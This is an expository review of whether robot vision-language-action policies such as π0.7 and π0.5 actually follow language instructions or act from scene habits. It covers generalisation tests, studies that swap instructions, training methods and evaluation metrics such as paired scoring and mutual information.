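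Subgoal images show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds from now. During training, many of these come from later in the same recording. When the robot is working, a separate model with 14 billion parameters generates them from the current view and step, and replaces them whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. This model started as an image generator and editor trained on web data, so it can draw the result of an instruction that no robot has carried out. π0.7 then has the simpler problem of finding movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one. Ai and colleagues left out parts of the prompt at random during training so that π0.7 would also work without them.

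### Unfamiliar kitchens and reversed tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as tidying objects away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed a much higher share of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

In a test with objects on an office desk, all three models could follow plain instructions like "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did much better than the others when the instruction described the object indirectly, for example as something a person would use to eat soup. Subgoal images raised its score further, probably because the image model also had to identify the intended object.

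The most demanding instructions contradicted the training data. Many robot models do the usual task in a familiar scene even when the instruction asks for something else. In π0.7's training data, a robot clearing a table ("bussing") always put dishes in the dish bin and rubbish in the rubbish bin. In "reverse bussing", the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin, for one point each. A robot that sorted as in training would score zero, and one that chose a bin at random for each object would average half the points. π0.7 scored much higher than its predecessors.

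In the second reversed task, the robot moved a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data only showed food going the other way. π0.7 needed subgoal images to do this well. The scoring is less strict than for reverse bussing, because four of the six points are for opening and closing doors, which the familiar task also requires. Reverse bussing is therefore better evidence that the model can act against a pattern in its training data.

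π0.7 coped with reversals far better than Lampinen and McClelland's agent. It had pretrained language, far more varied tasks and much more data, and any of these might explain the difference. Its reversals also break up into short instructions such as "put the plate in the trash", and the robot had practised picking up plates and putting things in the trash.

Variety in the training data clearly mattered. Ai and colleagues retrained the model without the 20% of its robot data that contained the most varied tasks. It did much worse on short new tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. Moisio's experiments with invented verbs gave a similar result for text.

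The new tasks in that comparison came from a set that included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could often do such tasks at the first attempt. It also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, succeeding 80% of the time, although its training data had no examples of those arms handling laundry. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time controlling the arms remotely. In general, Ai and colleagues put success at 60 to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

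A robot that fails one time in four is not much use in most kitchens or factories, so developers still train models for particular jobs. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company says the newest model, which it doesn't name, learns new tasks from less data. Developers upload recordings from their own robots and train the model further before using it, so the service is designed for adapting a model to a task, not for zero-shot use.

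### The air fryer

π0.7 was less successful with longer unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the release, describes what happened when the robot received only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After some false starts it did part of the task, but it didn't finish.

It did much better when a person coached it through the steps:

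1. Grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand.
2. Open the air fryer with the left hand.
3. Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand.
4. Put the sweet potato into the air fryer.
5. Close the air fryer.

The coach supplied the plan, and the robot had to work out what each step meant for an unfamiliar appliance. Following the steps was itself a considerable achievement, since π0.5 and π0.6 did very badly even with coaching. But the result doesn't show π0.7 can plan an unfamiliar task, and the failed attempt suggests it often can't. Gemma 3 had very probably processed descriptions of how to use an air fryer, but, as with untuned Gemini, this did not mean the model could use that information to act.

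Ai and colleagues then used recordings of the coaching to train a second model that gives π0.7 instructions one step at a time. With this model replacing the human coach, the robot loaded the air fryer about as well as before. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements, but the second model had trained on instructions for this task, so this success was not zero-shot either.

### Was the air fryer really new?

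The researchers had not deliberately collected any recordings of a robot cooking with an air fryer. After a long search of the training data, they found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer. They also found recordings in DROID, a public robot dataset, that show a different type of robot arm with an air fryer. Physical Intelligence says these episodes look quite different from what its robot did, and takes the result as a sign that π0.7 can combine skills.

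The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID video, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of the task except that the task uses a sweet potato. The Decoder compares this to data contamination in language models, where a model appears to solve a test problem but has trained on something very similar.

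Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish which tasks are truly unseen in such a large collection, because related skills may appear under another label or as part of another task. They argue that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar pieces, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is entirely new or a new mixture of old ones, since nobody has to collect data for the task in either case.

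That reply is adequate for someone who wants to use the robot, but less so for someone who wants to predict what it will do with the next appliance. If π0.7 succeeded because it had trained on recordings of an arm putting something in an air fryer, it may fail with an appliance that isn't in its training data. If it combined general skills of opening, placing and closing, it should do about as well with the next appliance as it did with the air fryer.

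Simple copying doesn't explain the evidence very well. The DROID arm has a different shape from π0.7's two-armed robot, so the same motor commands would not work. The robot also failed when it received only the one-line instruction, which would be surprising if it had memorised the whole task. The movements were probably new, but the robot could have learned from the recordings that the drawer slides out and that things go inside.

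"Unseen" therefore has to specify which part of training lacked the task:

| Test | What was missing from training | What training included or probably included |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 on IFBench | The 58 kinds of constraint, in reinforcement learning | Practice in copying, counting and formatting |
| SIMA 2 in Minecraft | Demonstrations and practice in the game | Large amounts of text about Minecraft |
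| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Demonstrations and practice in the game | Similar games, and perhaps some text about this one, which went on sale in June 2024 |
| π0.7 and the air fryer | Recordings made for this task | Two episodes of closing an air fryer, the DROID recordings, and web data |

DeepMind chose ASKA partly because it was recent. It also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, had just generated, so those exact scenes can't have been in any training data. The agent found its way to landmarks in many of these worlds, but the zero-shot results are examples without a success rate, and walking to a visible object is one of its easier tasks.

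A direct test for π0.7 would be to remove every air fryer recording, retrain the model and coach it again. Ai and colleagues did something similar when they removed the most varied 20% of their data, which shows that variety matters in general but not what any particular recording contributed. Retraining a model this large for each disputed task would be expensive, and a search for the relevant recordings could miss one whose label doesn't mention an air fryer. A cheaper test is to build a one-of-a-kind appliance that opens in an unfamiliar way and see whether the robot can use it from a description.

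## Do robot policies follow the instruction or the scene?

A robot that picks up the ketchup when someone asks for the milk may not have learned the word "milk", or it may have learned the word but also learned to pick up the ketchup at that table. π0.7 could act against its training data in the reversed tasks, but several studies from 2026 found that other robot policies often repeat what they learned to do in a scene, regardless of the instruction.

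Most of these policies learn by imitation. People typically set up a scene and record one task in it many times, so the scene alone is often enough to predict what the robot should do.

### A policy that never reads the sentence

Suppose the training data include a table with a mug on the left and a book on the right. In every recording at this table, the instruction is "pick up the mug" and the arm moves left. If the training loss is the squared difference between the policy's output and the recorded movement, a policy that follows the instruction has a loss of 0 on these recordings. A policy that ignores the instruction and always moves left at this table also has a loss of 0. The two behave differently only when someone asks for the book, because the second policy still moves left.

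Now suppose half the recordings show the robot picking up the book. A policy that ignores the sentence has to give the same output for both tasks. Its best output is 0, halfway between them, which gives a loss of 1 on every recording. The policy that uses the sentence still has a loss of 0.

This part of the explanation also applies to reinforcement learning. If only picking up the mug ever earns a reward at this table, an agent can earn full reward without using the instruction, much as Lampinen and McClelland's agent could approach red from the picture alone. But reinforcement learning does not depend on recordings. An engineer with a simulator can ask for a random object in each episode with almost no extra work, whereas every extra task in an imitation dataset needs new demonstrations.

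Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here *v* is the image, ℓ the sentence and *a* the action. H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the sentence is once the image is known, and I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much knowing the sentence then reduces uncertainty about the action. If the table always comes with "pick up the mug", both are zero. If the sentence asks for the mug and the book equally often, H(ℓ | v) is one bit, and with ten equally common tasks it is about 3.3 bits. Lian and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to depend on the sentence when H(ℓ | v) is zero. The inequality shows only that such data don't favor a policy that uses the sentence over one that ignores it, since both can fit the data equally well.

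To measure how much success needs no language, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on images alone, as an instruction-blind baseline. On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

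| LIBERO task group | Tasks per scene | Success with instructions (%) | Success without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 1 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 10 | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, and the model without instructions did about as well as one that picks a task at random. In the other groups, a success rate above 90% is almost no evidence that a policy understands language.

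The shortcut of ignoring the instruction works less well when the training data is more varied. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lacking instructions raised the loss by more than 60%, so they did help, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. The model trained without instructions also almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings.

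### Asking for a different object

An instruction swap tests more directly what a policy has learned, because it changes only the requested task and keeps the scene fixed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports swaps on four models. Two of them, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future video.

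The simulated tests used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object group. Each contains six objects and a basket, and each comes with one task in training, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues replaced "ketchup" with each of the other five objects in turn. All of them were visible and within reach, and each was the target in some other training scene. The researchers also tested the two vision-language-action models on real robots in six scenes. These are the percentages of attempts:

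| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
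| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

A robot choosing among the six objects at random would go for the requested one about 17% of the time, so every model did worse than chance. Predicting video did not help.

The models were somewhat sensitive to language. Jiang and colleagues also gave them randomly generated sentences like "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully". π0.5's success at the original task then fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object scenes, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal scene, where the image can't identify the task. Replacing only the nouns with random ones had much less effect in the Object scenes, where π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time.

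### The requested object is encoded

Fine-tuning did not appear to erase the difference between "milk" and "ketchup" from the models' internal vectors. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a piece of information from those vectors. They averaged the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words and trained a probe to identify the requested object. If the instruction asked for milk in the ketchup scene, the right answer was milk. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning.

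This rules out a complete loss of the word, but the test is fairly easy to pass because "milk" enters the network at the same positions that the probe reads. The vectors that the action component receives are more informative. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined these vectors in 45 attempts in which π0.5 received an altered instruction and carried out some other task from its training. They computed the vectors that each of the ten training instructions would produce for the same image, and checked which were closest to those from the altered instruction. In 34 of the 45 attempts, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out. So in these failures, the wrong task was usually already present in what the action component received.

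Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the instruction contributes to the movement. In a Transformer, attention adds up contributions from the image, the words and the robot's own state. They calculated each input's share from the size of its contribution, *e*, summed over all layers:

share of input j = ‖e_j‖ / Σ ‖e_k‖

For π0.5, the words of the instruction accounted for 26 to 28% of the total on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. For GR00T, they accounted for 19 to 23% on LIBERO and 14% on the real robot. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target word stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

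A small share does not necessarily mean weak control, because the single word "milk" should be enough to redirect an arm. The effect of fine-tuning is more informative. Beforehand, the instruction vectors in π0.5 grouped by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, as expected if the training data pair every scene with one object. Jiang and colleagues say their analyses do not establish the cause of the failure.

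### Scenes with several tasks

The same kinds of model follow swapped instructions well when several tasks share a scene in training. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed the newly requested task in 92% and 96% of episodes in the Goal scene. In the Object scenes, GR00T had completed the requested task 0.5% of the time. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), each model tested in the Goal scene completed the newly requested task in 76 to 99% of episodes and never completed the original one.

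Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trained a single policy both on scenes where only the instruction identified the task and on scenes where the layout did. When the instructions were swapped, the policy obeyed them 98% of the time in the first kind of scene and 0% of the time in the second. Because the same policy did both, the result ruled out the explanation that some models are better at language. The policy could evidently use language, but did so only in scenes where training had required it.

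Other policies ignore the instruction less completely. When Xie and Alanwar swapped the instruction in scenes whose layout identifies the task, π0.5 followed the new instruction in 28% of episodes and completed neither task in 42%. A network can also ignore a visual cue if it can already identify the task from language. When Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image, such a policy never learned to use the tag.

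### The sentence can be a shortcut too

A high score in the Goal scene still doesn't show that a policy understands its instruction. Each of the ten instructions has its own set of similar demonstrations, so a policy could simply memorize which movement goes with which sentence. SmolVLA seems to have done something like this. It completed its own tasks in 77.6% of episodes, but in only 16.0% when *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* added two neutral words to the instruction, and in 2.4% when it added eight. Two other models, X-VLA and VLA-JEPA, were unaffected.

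Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 for the same habit by changing tasks so that the familiar movement was wrong, such as by swapping two objects or asking for a plate on the cabinet instead of a bowl. In 69% of the 381 attempts they watched, the robot carried out the original task, another task from training, or a mixture of two. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27% and did nothing coherent in 4%. GR00T N1.7 followed the new requirement in only 14% of its attempts.

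In nine attempts, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them by ten centimetres. Every time, the arm adjusted for the shift and reached accurately for the object that had taken the target's usual place. So the policy used the camera image to guide its movement rather than replaying a fixed one. The instruction influenced which movement the policy chose, but the policy did not use it to find the object in the image.

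### Scenes that need the sentence

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that makes both shortcuts much less useful. In every scene, at least two actions look sensible and are physically possible, but only one matches the instruction. In one group of tasks, the robot has to pick one kind of object out of six. In another, it has to choose among three objects of the same kind by colour, size, shape or material. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 demonstrations per task, with the objects balanced, and tested it on new layouts.

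They then swapped π0.5's instructions in 100 scenes with objects it had not trained on. The arm reached the target 74% of the time with the original instruction and 72% of the time when the instruction named another object. In Jiang's simulated scenes, π0.5 had gone for the requested object only 13% of the time.

The results probably differ because "original" means something different in each test. In Jiang's scenes, the model had trained to pick up the original object in the same setting, so the new instruction conflicted with its training. In InstructMove, the scene was new, and the original object was just the one the researchers named first. The 72% therefore shows that π0.5 can use a noun to choose among unfamiliar objects, but not that it can follow a noun that conflicts with its training.

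Spatial instructions were harder. When the robot had to pick, for example, the cup to the left of a box, with a second cup elsewhere, the four models reached the right cup in 36 to 51% of attempts, no better than choosing at random. Clutter also causes errors without any swap. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in simulated rooms without further training. In cluttered scenes, the policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time.

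### What happens without an instruction?

Zhao and colleagues also gave π0.5 an empty instruction, and the arm reached for an object in all 100 scenes. Jang and colleagues tested six trained models with an empty instruction in the Goal scene, starting each from the same 200 arrangements. All six moved in every episode, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94.0% of episodes. π0.5 had the highest rate and most often put the bowl on the plate. The sixth model, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes.

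When given impossible requests, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the two versions of GR00T also completed some unrequested task, in 61% and 73% of episodes. Imitation data explain this well, since every recording pairs an instruction with a movement and none shows a robot waiting.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep the robot still:

- They put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This stopped none of the six models, and three of them completed unrequested tasks more often.
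- They compared the first movements a model planned for the given instruction with those it planned for an empty one, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five models. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of proper instructions and let through 34% of episodes with the instruction "xxx".
- They fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or random text. In 1,800 test episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", it never completed a task, although the arm often drifted.

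The fine-tuned models still completed a task in 66 to 70% of episodes when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, which is much easier than recognising an impossible instruction.

### Instructions about how to act

On gSCAN, networks often found the right object but failed to move "cautiously" or "while spinning". Robot policies have a similar weakness. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by five models in SimplerEnv and had a vision-language model write a correction for each failure from a video of it. They reran each attempt in one of three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, or with the opposite correction.

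For the three general-purpose models, the plain retry succeeded in 28% of cases, the correction in 13% and the opposite correction in 12%. The retry had an advantage because the corrected attempts reused the random seed that had already failed. Comparing the two corrections avoids this problem and suggests that the models barely used the content of the advice. Two models designed to follow instructions better, one of them LangForce, did not clearly benefit from the correction either.

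Park and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training data, which uses one sentence to describe a whole recording in which the arm approaches, grasps and carries. They added 272,662 movement descriptions, one for each segment, and retrained the models. To test whether the arm now followed corrections, they compared its paths under opposite corrections. It moved further in the stated direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models retrained without the descriptions and 50% by chance. Task success did not consistently improve.

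The new skill was also narrow. Park and colleagues built tasks where the instruction specifies how to act, such as grasping a carrot "by the green end" or approaching it from the side that an invisible barrier leaves open. When the retrained models grasped the carrot, they held the correct end only 35% of the time, and none of their successful approaches avoided the barrier. Most of the added descriptions were about directions of motion, and hardly any mentioned parts of objects. Guru and colleagues found that policies grasped the appropriate part of an object, such as the handle of a hot pan, only about half the time, even with very specific prompts.

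### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce tries to make better use of existing recordings by changing the training objective. It starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is the habit: what the robot usually does in this scene. The fraction measures how much more likely the sentence becomes once the action is known. If the scene already gives the sentence away, the fraction is about 1 and only the habit remains. Lian and colleagues therefore want training to increase the logarithm of the fraction:

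log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

To put this into practice, they add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and pass only the queries' vectors to the action component. Each token can draw information only from tokens before it, so their order determines what the queries contain:

1. With the order image, queries, sentence, the queries contain only visual information, and the action component learns the habit.
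2. With the order image, sentence, queries, they contain both, and the action component learns the full policy. The robot uses only this order after training.
3. An extra term, *R*, rewards the network when the queries from the first order make the sentence easier to predict than the image alone does.

The total loss is:

loss = 0.7 × (error of the full policy) + 0.3 × (error of the habit) − 0.1 × R

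The term *R* only roughly approximates the fraction in Bayes' rule. Its queries depend on the image alone, so in principle they can't contain any information about the sentence that isn't in the image.

Even so, LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the queries without the new objective accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. Both scores depend on grasping skill as well as understanding the instruction. A test on a real robot is more relevant, because the demonstrations for four vegetables all came from the same scene and the robot needed the instruction to choose among them. LangForce succeeded in 81% of these attempts, compared with 59% for the ordinary model.

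### Teaching movement before language

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach and deliberately train the habit first. They argue that the problem starts with an action component initialized with random values. Its training data pairs a single sentence with hundreds of images, so it quickly learns to rely on the images, and the resulting training signals also damage the pretrained model's knowledge of language.

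APT therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the action component learns to predict movements from images alone, while the pretrained model stays fixed. In the second, Xu and colleagues add new layers between the existing ones, include the instruction as an input, and train on complete data. A learned gate controls how much each layer takes from the pretrained model, which helps preserve the movements learned in the first stage.

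They compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. One set of tests exchanges the positions of objects, and another asks for a different object in the same scene. Averaged over the four task groups, the success rates were:

| Model | Exchanged positions (%) | Different object requested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, with the pretrained model also trained in the second stage | 27 | 28 |

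LangForce did better than π0.5 when the sentence changed but worse when the positions changed, perhaps because it relied too heavily on the sentence. APT did better on both, though it still failed more than 70% of the time. The scores for different objects may be misleading, because Chen and colleagues warn that the released LIBERO-PRO code gave policies the original instruction in these tests. If Xu and colleagues used that code unchanged, π0.5's 1% score doesn't measure its understanding.

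Xu and colleagues also tested APT outside LIBERO-PRO. In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 84% of the time, and 56% without the first stage. On a real robot, it placed unfamiliar objects correctly in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for π0.5.

### Changing the demonstrations

Lian and colleagues regard better data as the more fundamental solution, and recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible. In the example with the mug and the book, this means adding demonstrations of picking up the book. Changing only the label on an existing recording doesn't make a counterfactual demonstration, because the arm still goes to the mug. Jiang and colleagues mention one such method, CAST, which adds alternative instructions and actions to data for navigation robots.

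Training on several tasks per scene keeps a policy from inferring the task from the scene alone, but the policy can still match each sentence to one movement. Chen and colleagues address this by keeping the sentence but changing the scene so that it requires a different movement. In simulation, they mirror a recorded scene, replay the mirrored movement, and keep the recording if it succeeds. The change has to be easy to see. When they mirrored scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects in addition to mirroring from front to back, avoided this drop.

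Training π0.5 on the new demonstrations, each alongside its counterpart, raised its success on exchanged positions from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. On a real robot arm, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Both versions trained on 400 demonstrations, so the improvement came from the greater variety of layouts, not from additional demonstrations.

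## How can a test show whether an agent understood the instruction?

A robot stands in front of a mug and a book. In half of its attempts someone asks for the mug, and in the other half for the book. One policy always takes the mug, and another takes one of the two at random. Both succeed in 50% of attempts, although neither uses the sentence. To expose them, a researcher can give both instructions in the same scene, in separate attempts, and count a success only when the robot gets both right:

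| Policy | Average success (%) | Both instructions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the mug | 50 | 0 |
| Takes one at random | 50 | 25 |
| Follows the instruction | 100 | 100 |

The random policy gets both right a quarter of the time because it has to guess correctly twice. The two scores have a simple relationship:

average success − paired success = ½ × (share of pairs with exactly one success)

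The policy that always takes the mug succeeds exactly once in every pair, so its gap is 50 points. The random policy succeeds exactly once in half of the pairs, so its gap is 25 points.

Self-driving models that take spoken requests do poorly under paired scoring. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pairs requests such as turning left and going straight at a junction where both are safe. Both runs start with the same map, traffic and random seed, and only the passenger's request differs. In the main simulator, for 93.2% of successful runs, the matching run with the other request failed. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along its route, but it never completed both requests in a pair.

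A one-sided result doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence. A self-driving car might understand "go straight" and still stall at the junction. It helps to record what happened in the failed runs, as Xie and Alanwar did when they swapped π0.5's instructions. The policy did the scene's usual task in 30% of episodes, which is clear evidence that it was relying on the scene rather than the instruction. The episodes in which it completed neither the usual task nor the instructed one are harder to interpret.

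The scene also has to stay the same when the instruction changes. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot policy appeared to follow opposite directions almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 when each instruction came with its usual image. The score fell to 0.37 with a different image of the same scene, so much of the apparent understanding had come from the image.

### Held-out tasks, guessing and missing instructions

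Most papers report success on held-out tasks. This is what a robot's owner cares about, but it depends on motor skill and clues in the scene as well as understanding. A policy can succeed without understanding the instruction if the task is obvious from the scene, or fail despite understanding it because its gripper slips.

Comparing the score with chance helps, if the researchers work out chance for the choice the agent actually faced. One way is to measure how far the agent got from guessing to perfection:

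(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A 60% success rate is 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score when the agent chooses between two objects, and 52% of the way when it chooses among six. A score far below chance points to a wrong habit, like the one Lampinen and McClelland's agent learned in the colour games. But a habit can also score above chance. If the mug is the correct object for 80% of the test instructions, an agent that always takes the mug scores 80%.

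An instruction-blind baseline reveals that habit, because it would also score 80%. Researchers can train a separate policy without instructions, as Lian and colleagues did, or give a finished policy an empty instruction. The second method requires no extra training but can underestimate how much of the task can be inferred from the scene, since the policy may never have received an empty instruction in training. Neither method detects an agent that has only memorised which movement goes with each sentence.

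### The right target and the finished task

Suppose a policy understands every instruction but drops the object half the time. It succeeds in 50% of attempts and completes both instructions in 25% of pairs, the same as a policy that picks an object at random. Recording which object the gripper approached distinguishes the two policies, because the first always approaches the correct object.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 simulated tasks. The fine-tuned version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, brought its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. Fang's team concludes that such models usually understand the instruction but fail to carry it out.

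However, the original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy can find the right object with little help from the instruction. An attempt also counts as correct if the gripper comes near the object at any point. When the researchers added other objects and described the target indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of attempts, compared with 99.0% in the original scenes. Scores for choosing the right object therefore need to be compared with chance, just as task success rates do.

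Grasping and understanding are also hard to separate completely. Fang and colleagues found that changing only the destination could shift a policy's grasp rate for the same object by up to 40 percentage points, even though the required grasp was identical.

### RoboFollow's four levels

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark in which the starting scene reveals little about the task. Up to 16 of its 75 training tasks share the same starting scene. Knowing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with an average of 0.88 bits across LIBERO's four task groups.

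The benchmark has four levels. In one scene, the robot learns to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball".

- At L0, both the scene and the instruction are familiar.
- At L1, the instruction stays the same but objects change places. If the red and green balls trade positions, the robot has to pick up a different block.
- At L2, the scene stays the same but the instruction combines familiar words in a new way, such as "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
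- At L3, both the layout and the instruction change.

The movements needed at every level also occur in training, so unfamiliar movements are unlikely to cause a failure. At each stage of a task, the robot earns an intent score for pursuing the right object, route or logical branch, and an execution score for physically completing that stage. A fifth of the score depends on the robot finishing properly and not going on to do something else.

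These are π0.5's results after fine-tuning, averaged over four groups of scenes that test spatial relations, object properties, ways of moving and simple logic:

| Level | Intent (%) | Execution (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Intent with an empty instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: nothing new | 92 | 90 | 90 | 15 |
| L1: new layout | 56 | 53 | 50 | 8 |
| L2: new instruction | 39 | 36 | 27 | 14 |
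| L3: both | 36 | 33 | 23 | 12 |

π0.5's intent and execution scores fall together, so it mostly failed by going after the wrong thing. The last column shows that it needed the instruction even at L0, so it wasn't ignoring the language, but it seems to have used each instruction largely as a label for a movement it had practised. The older π0 is a more extreme case. In the scenes about spatial relations, its intent score fell from 98% at L0 to zero at L1.

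The eight other policies that Guo's team tested had lower average intent scores than π0.5. In a separate experiment on object properties, doubling the demonstrations per task raised π0.5's intent score at L2 only from 33.5% to 37.8%. Object positions varied by only a centimetre or two within each training arrangement, and the team did not test training with more varied layouts, so the L1 scores show what a policy learns from narrow data rather than the best it could do.

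Asking a model questions about the scene is a poor substitute for watching what the robot does. Guo and colleagues tried this with 20 questions about objects, colours and positions. The vision-language part of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly, while Qwen3-VL, a stronger model, answered 19. Yet in the scenes the questions covered, a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of 6% at L1, while π0.5 scored 76%. The two policies differed in other ways too, including their earlier robot training, so this doesn't mean that knowledge of the scene is useless.

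### How much does the action depend on the instruction?

When a robot has many possible instructions and actions, researchers can summarise the connection between them in one number. One option is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that Lian and colleagues used, divided by the average uncertainty of the instruction and the action:

normalised mutual information = I(instruction; action) / ½[H(instruction) + H(action)]

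The score runs from 0, when the action is unrelated to the instruction, to 1, when each determines the other. In the example with the mug and the book, the policy that always takes the mug and the random policy both score 0, and the policy that follows instructions scores 1.

In *DexJoCo*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used normalised mutual information to check an apparent success. They trained π0.5 to control a simulated pair of robot hands that pick up a tablet and enter a one-digit password from 1 to 5. Then they tested it with passwords it had never received, such as "two", "1+1" and "one plus one". It pressed the correct digit in 36 to 38% of attempts. Guessing among the five digits would give 20%, so the policy might seem to have learned a little arithmetic.

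The agent had learned to press 2 about 35% of the time, whatever the instruction. When the password was "2+2", it pressed the correct digit in only 6% of attempts. Even for digits from training, it was right in only 10% of attempts for "1" and 11% for "4". The normalised mutual information between the instruction and the digit pressed was 0.015. A perfect policy would score about 0.66 with the formula above, rather than 1, because several of the seven test instructions call for the same digit.

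A statistical test found that the digit depended on the instruction (p = 0.006). With enough attempts, even a tiny dependence becomes statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more here. The policy also failed on trained digits, so it had never properly learned the task it was supposed to generalise from, and the result is weak evidence about generalisation.

Mutual information between instruction and action can be high even when a policy doesn't follow the instruction. A policy that takes the book when asked for the mug, and the mug when asked for the book, scores a perfect 1, because mutual information measures dependence, not correctness. The score can also be high for a policy that ignores language if each scene has its own instruction. A policy that takes the ketchup in the ketchup scene and the milk in the milk scene will appear to follow the instruction. Researchers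 therefore have to compare different instructions within the same scene. *CAST* (2025) does this by defining language following using the mutual information between instruction and action given the observation.

### Testing the parts before the whole

If a robot fails to put the red mug on the left shelf, it may not know "red", it may not know "left", or it may know both and fail to combine them. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, introduced a measure for the last case, called conditional composition success:

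conditional composition success = (joint tasks solved, among those whose parts were all solved alone) / (joint tasks whose parts were all solved alone)

A joint task counts toward the score only if the model solves each of its parts separately. If 60 joint tasks meet this condition and the model solves 45 of them, it scores 75%.

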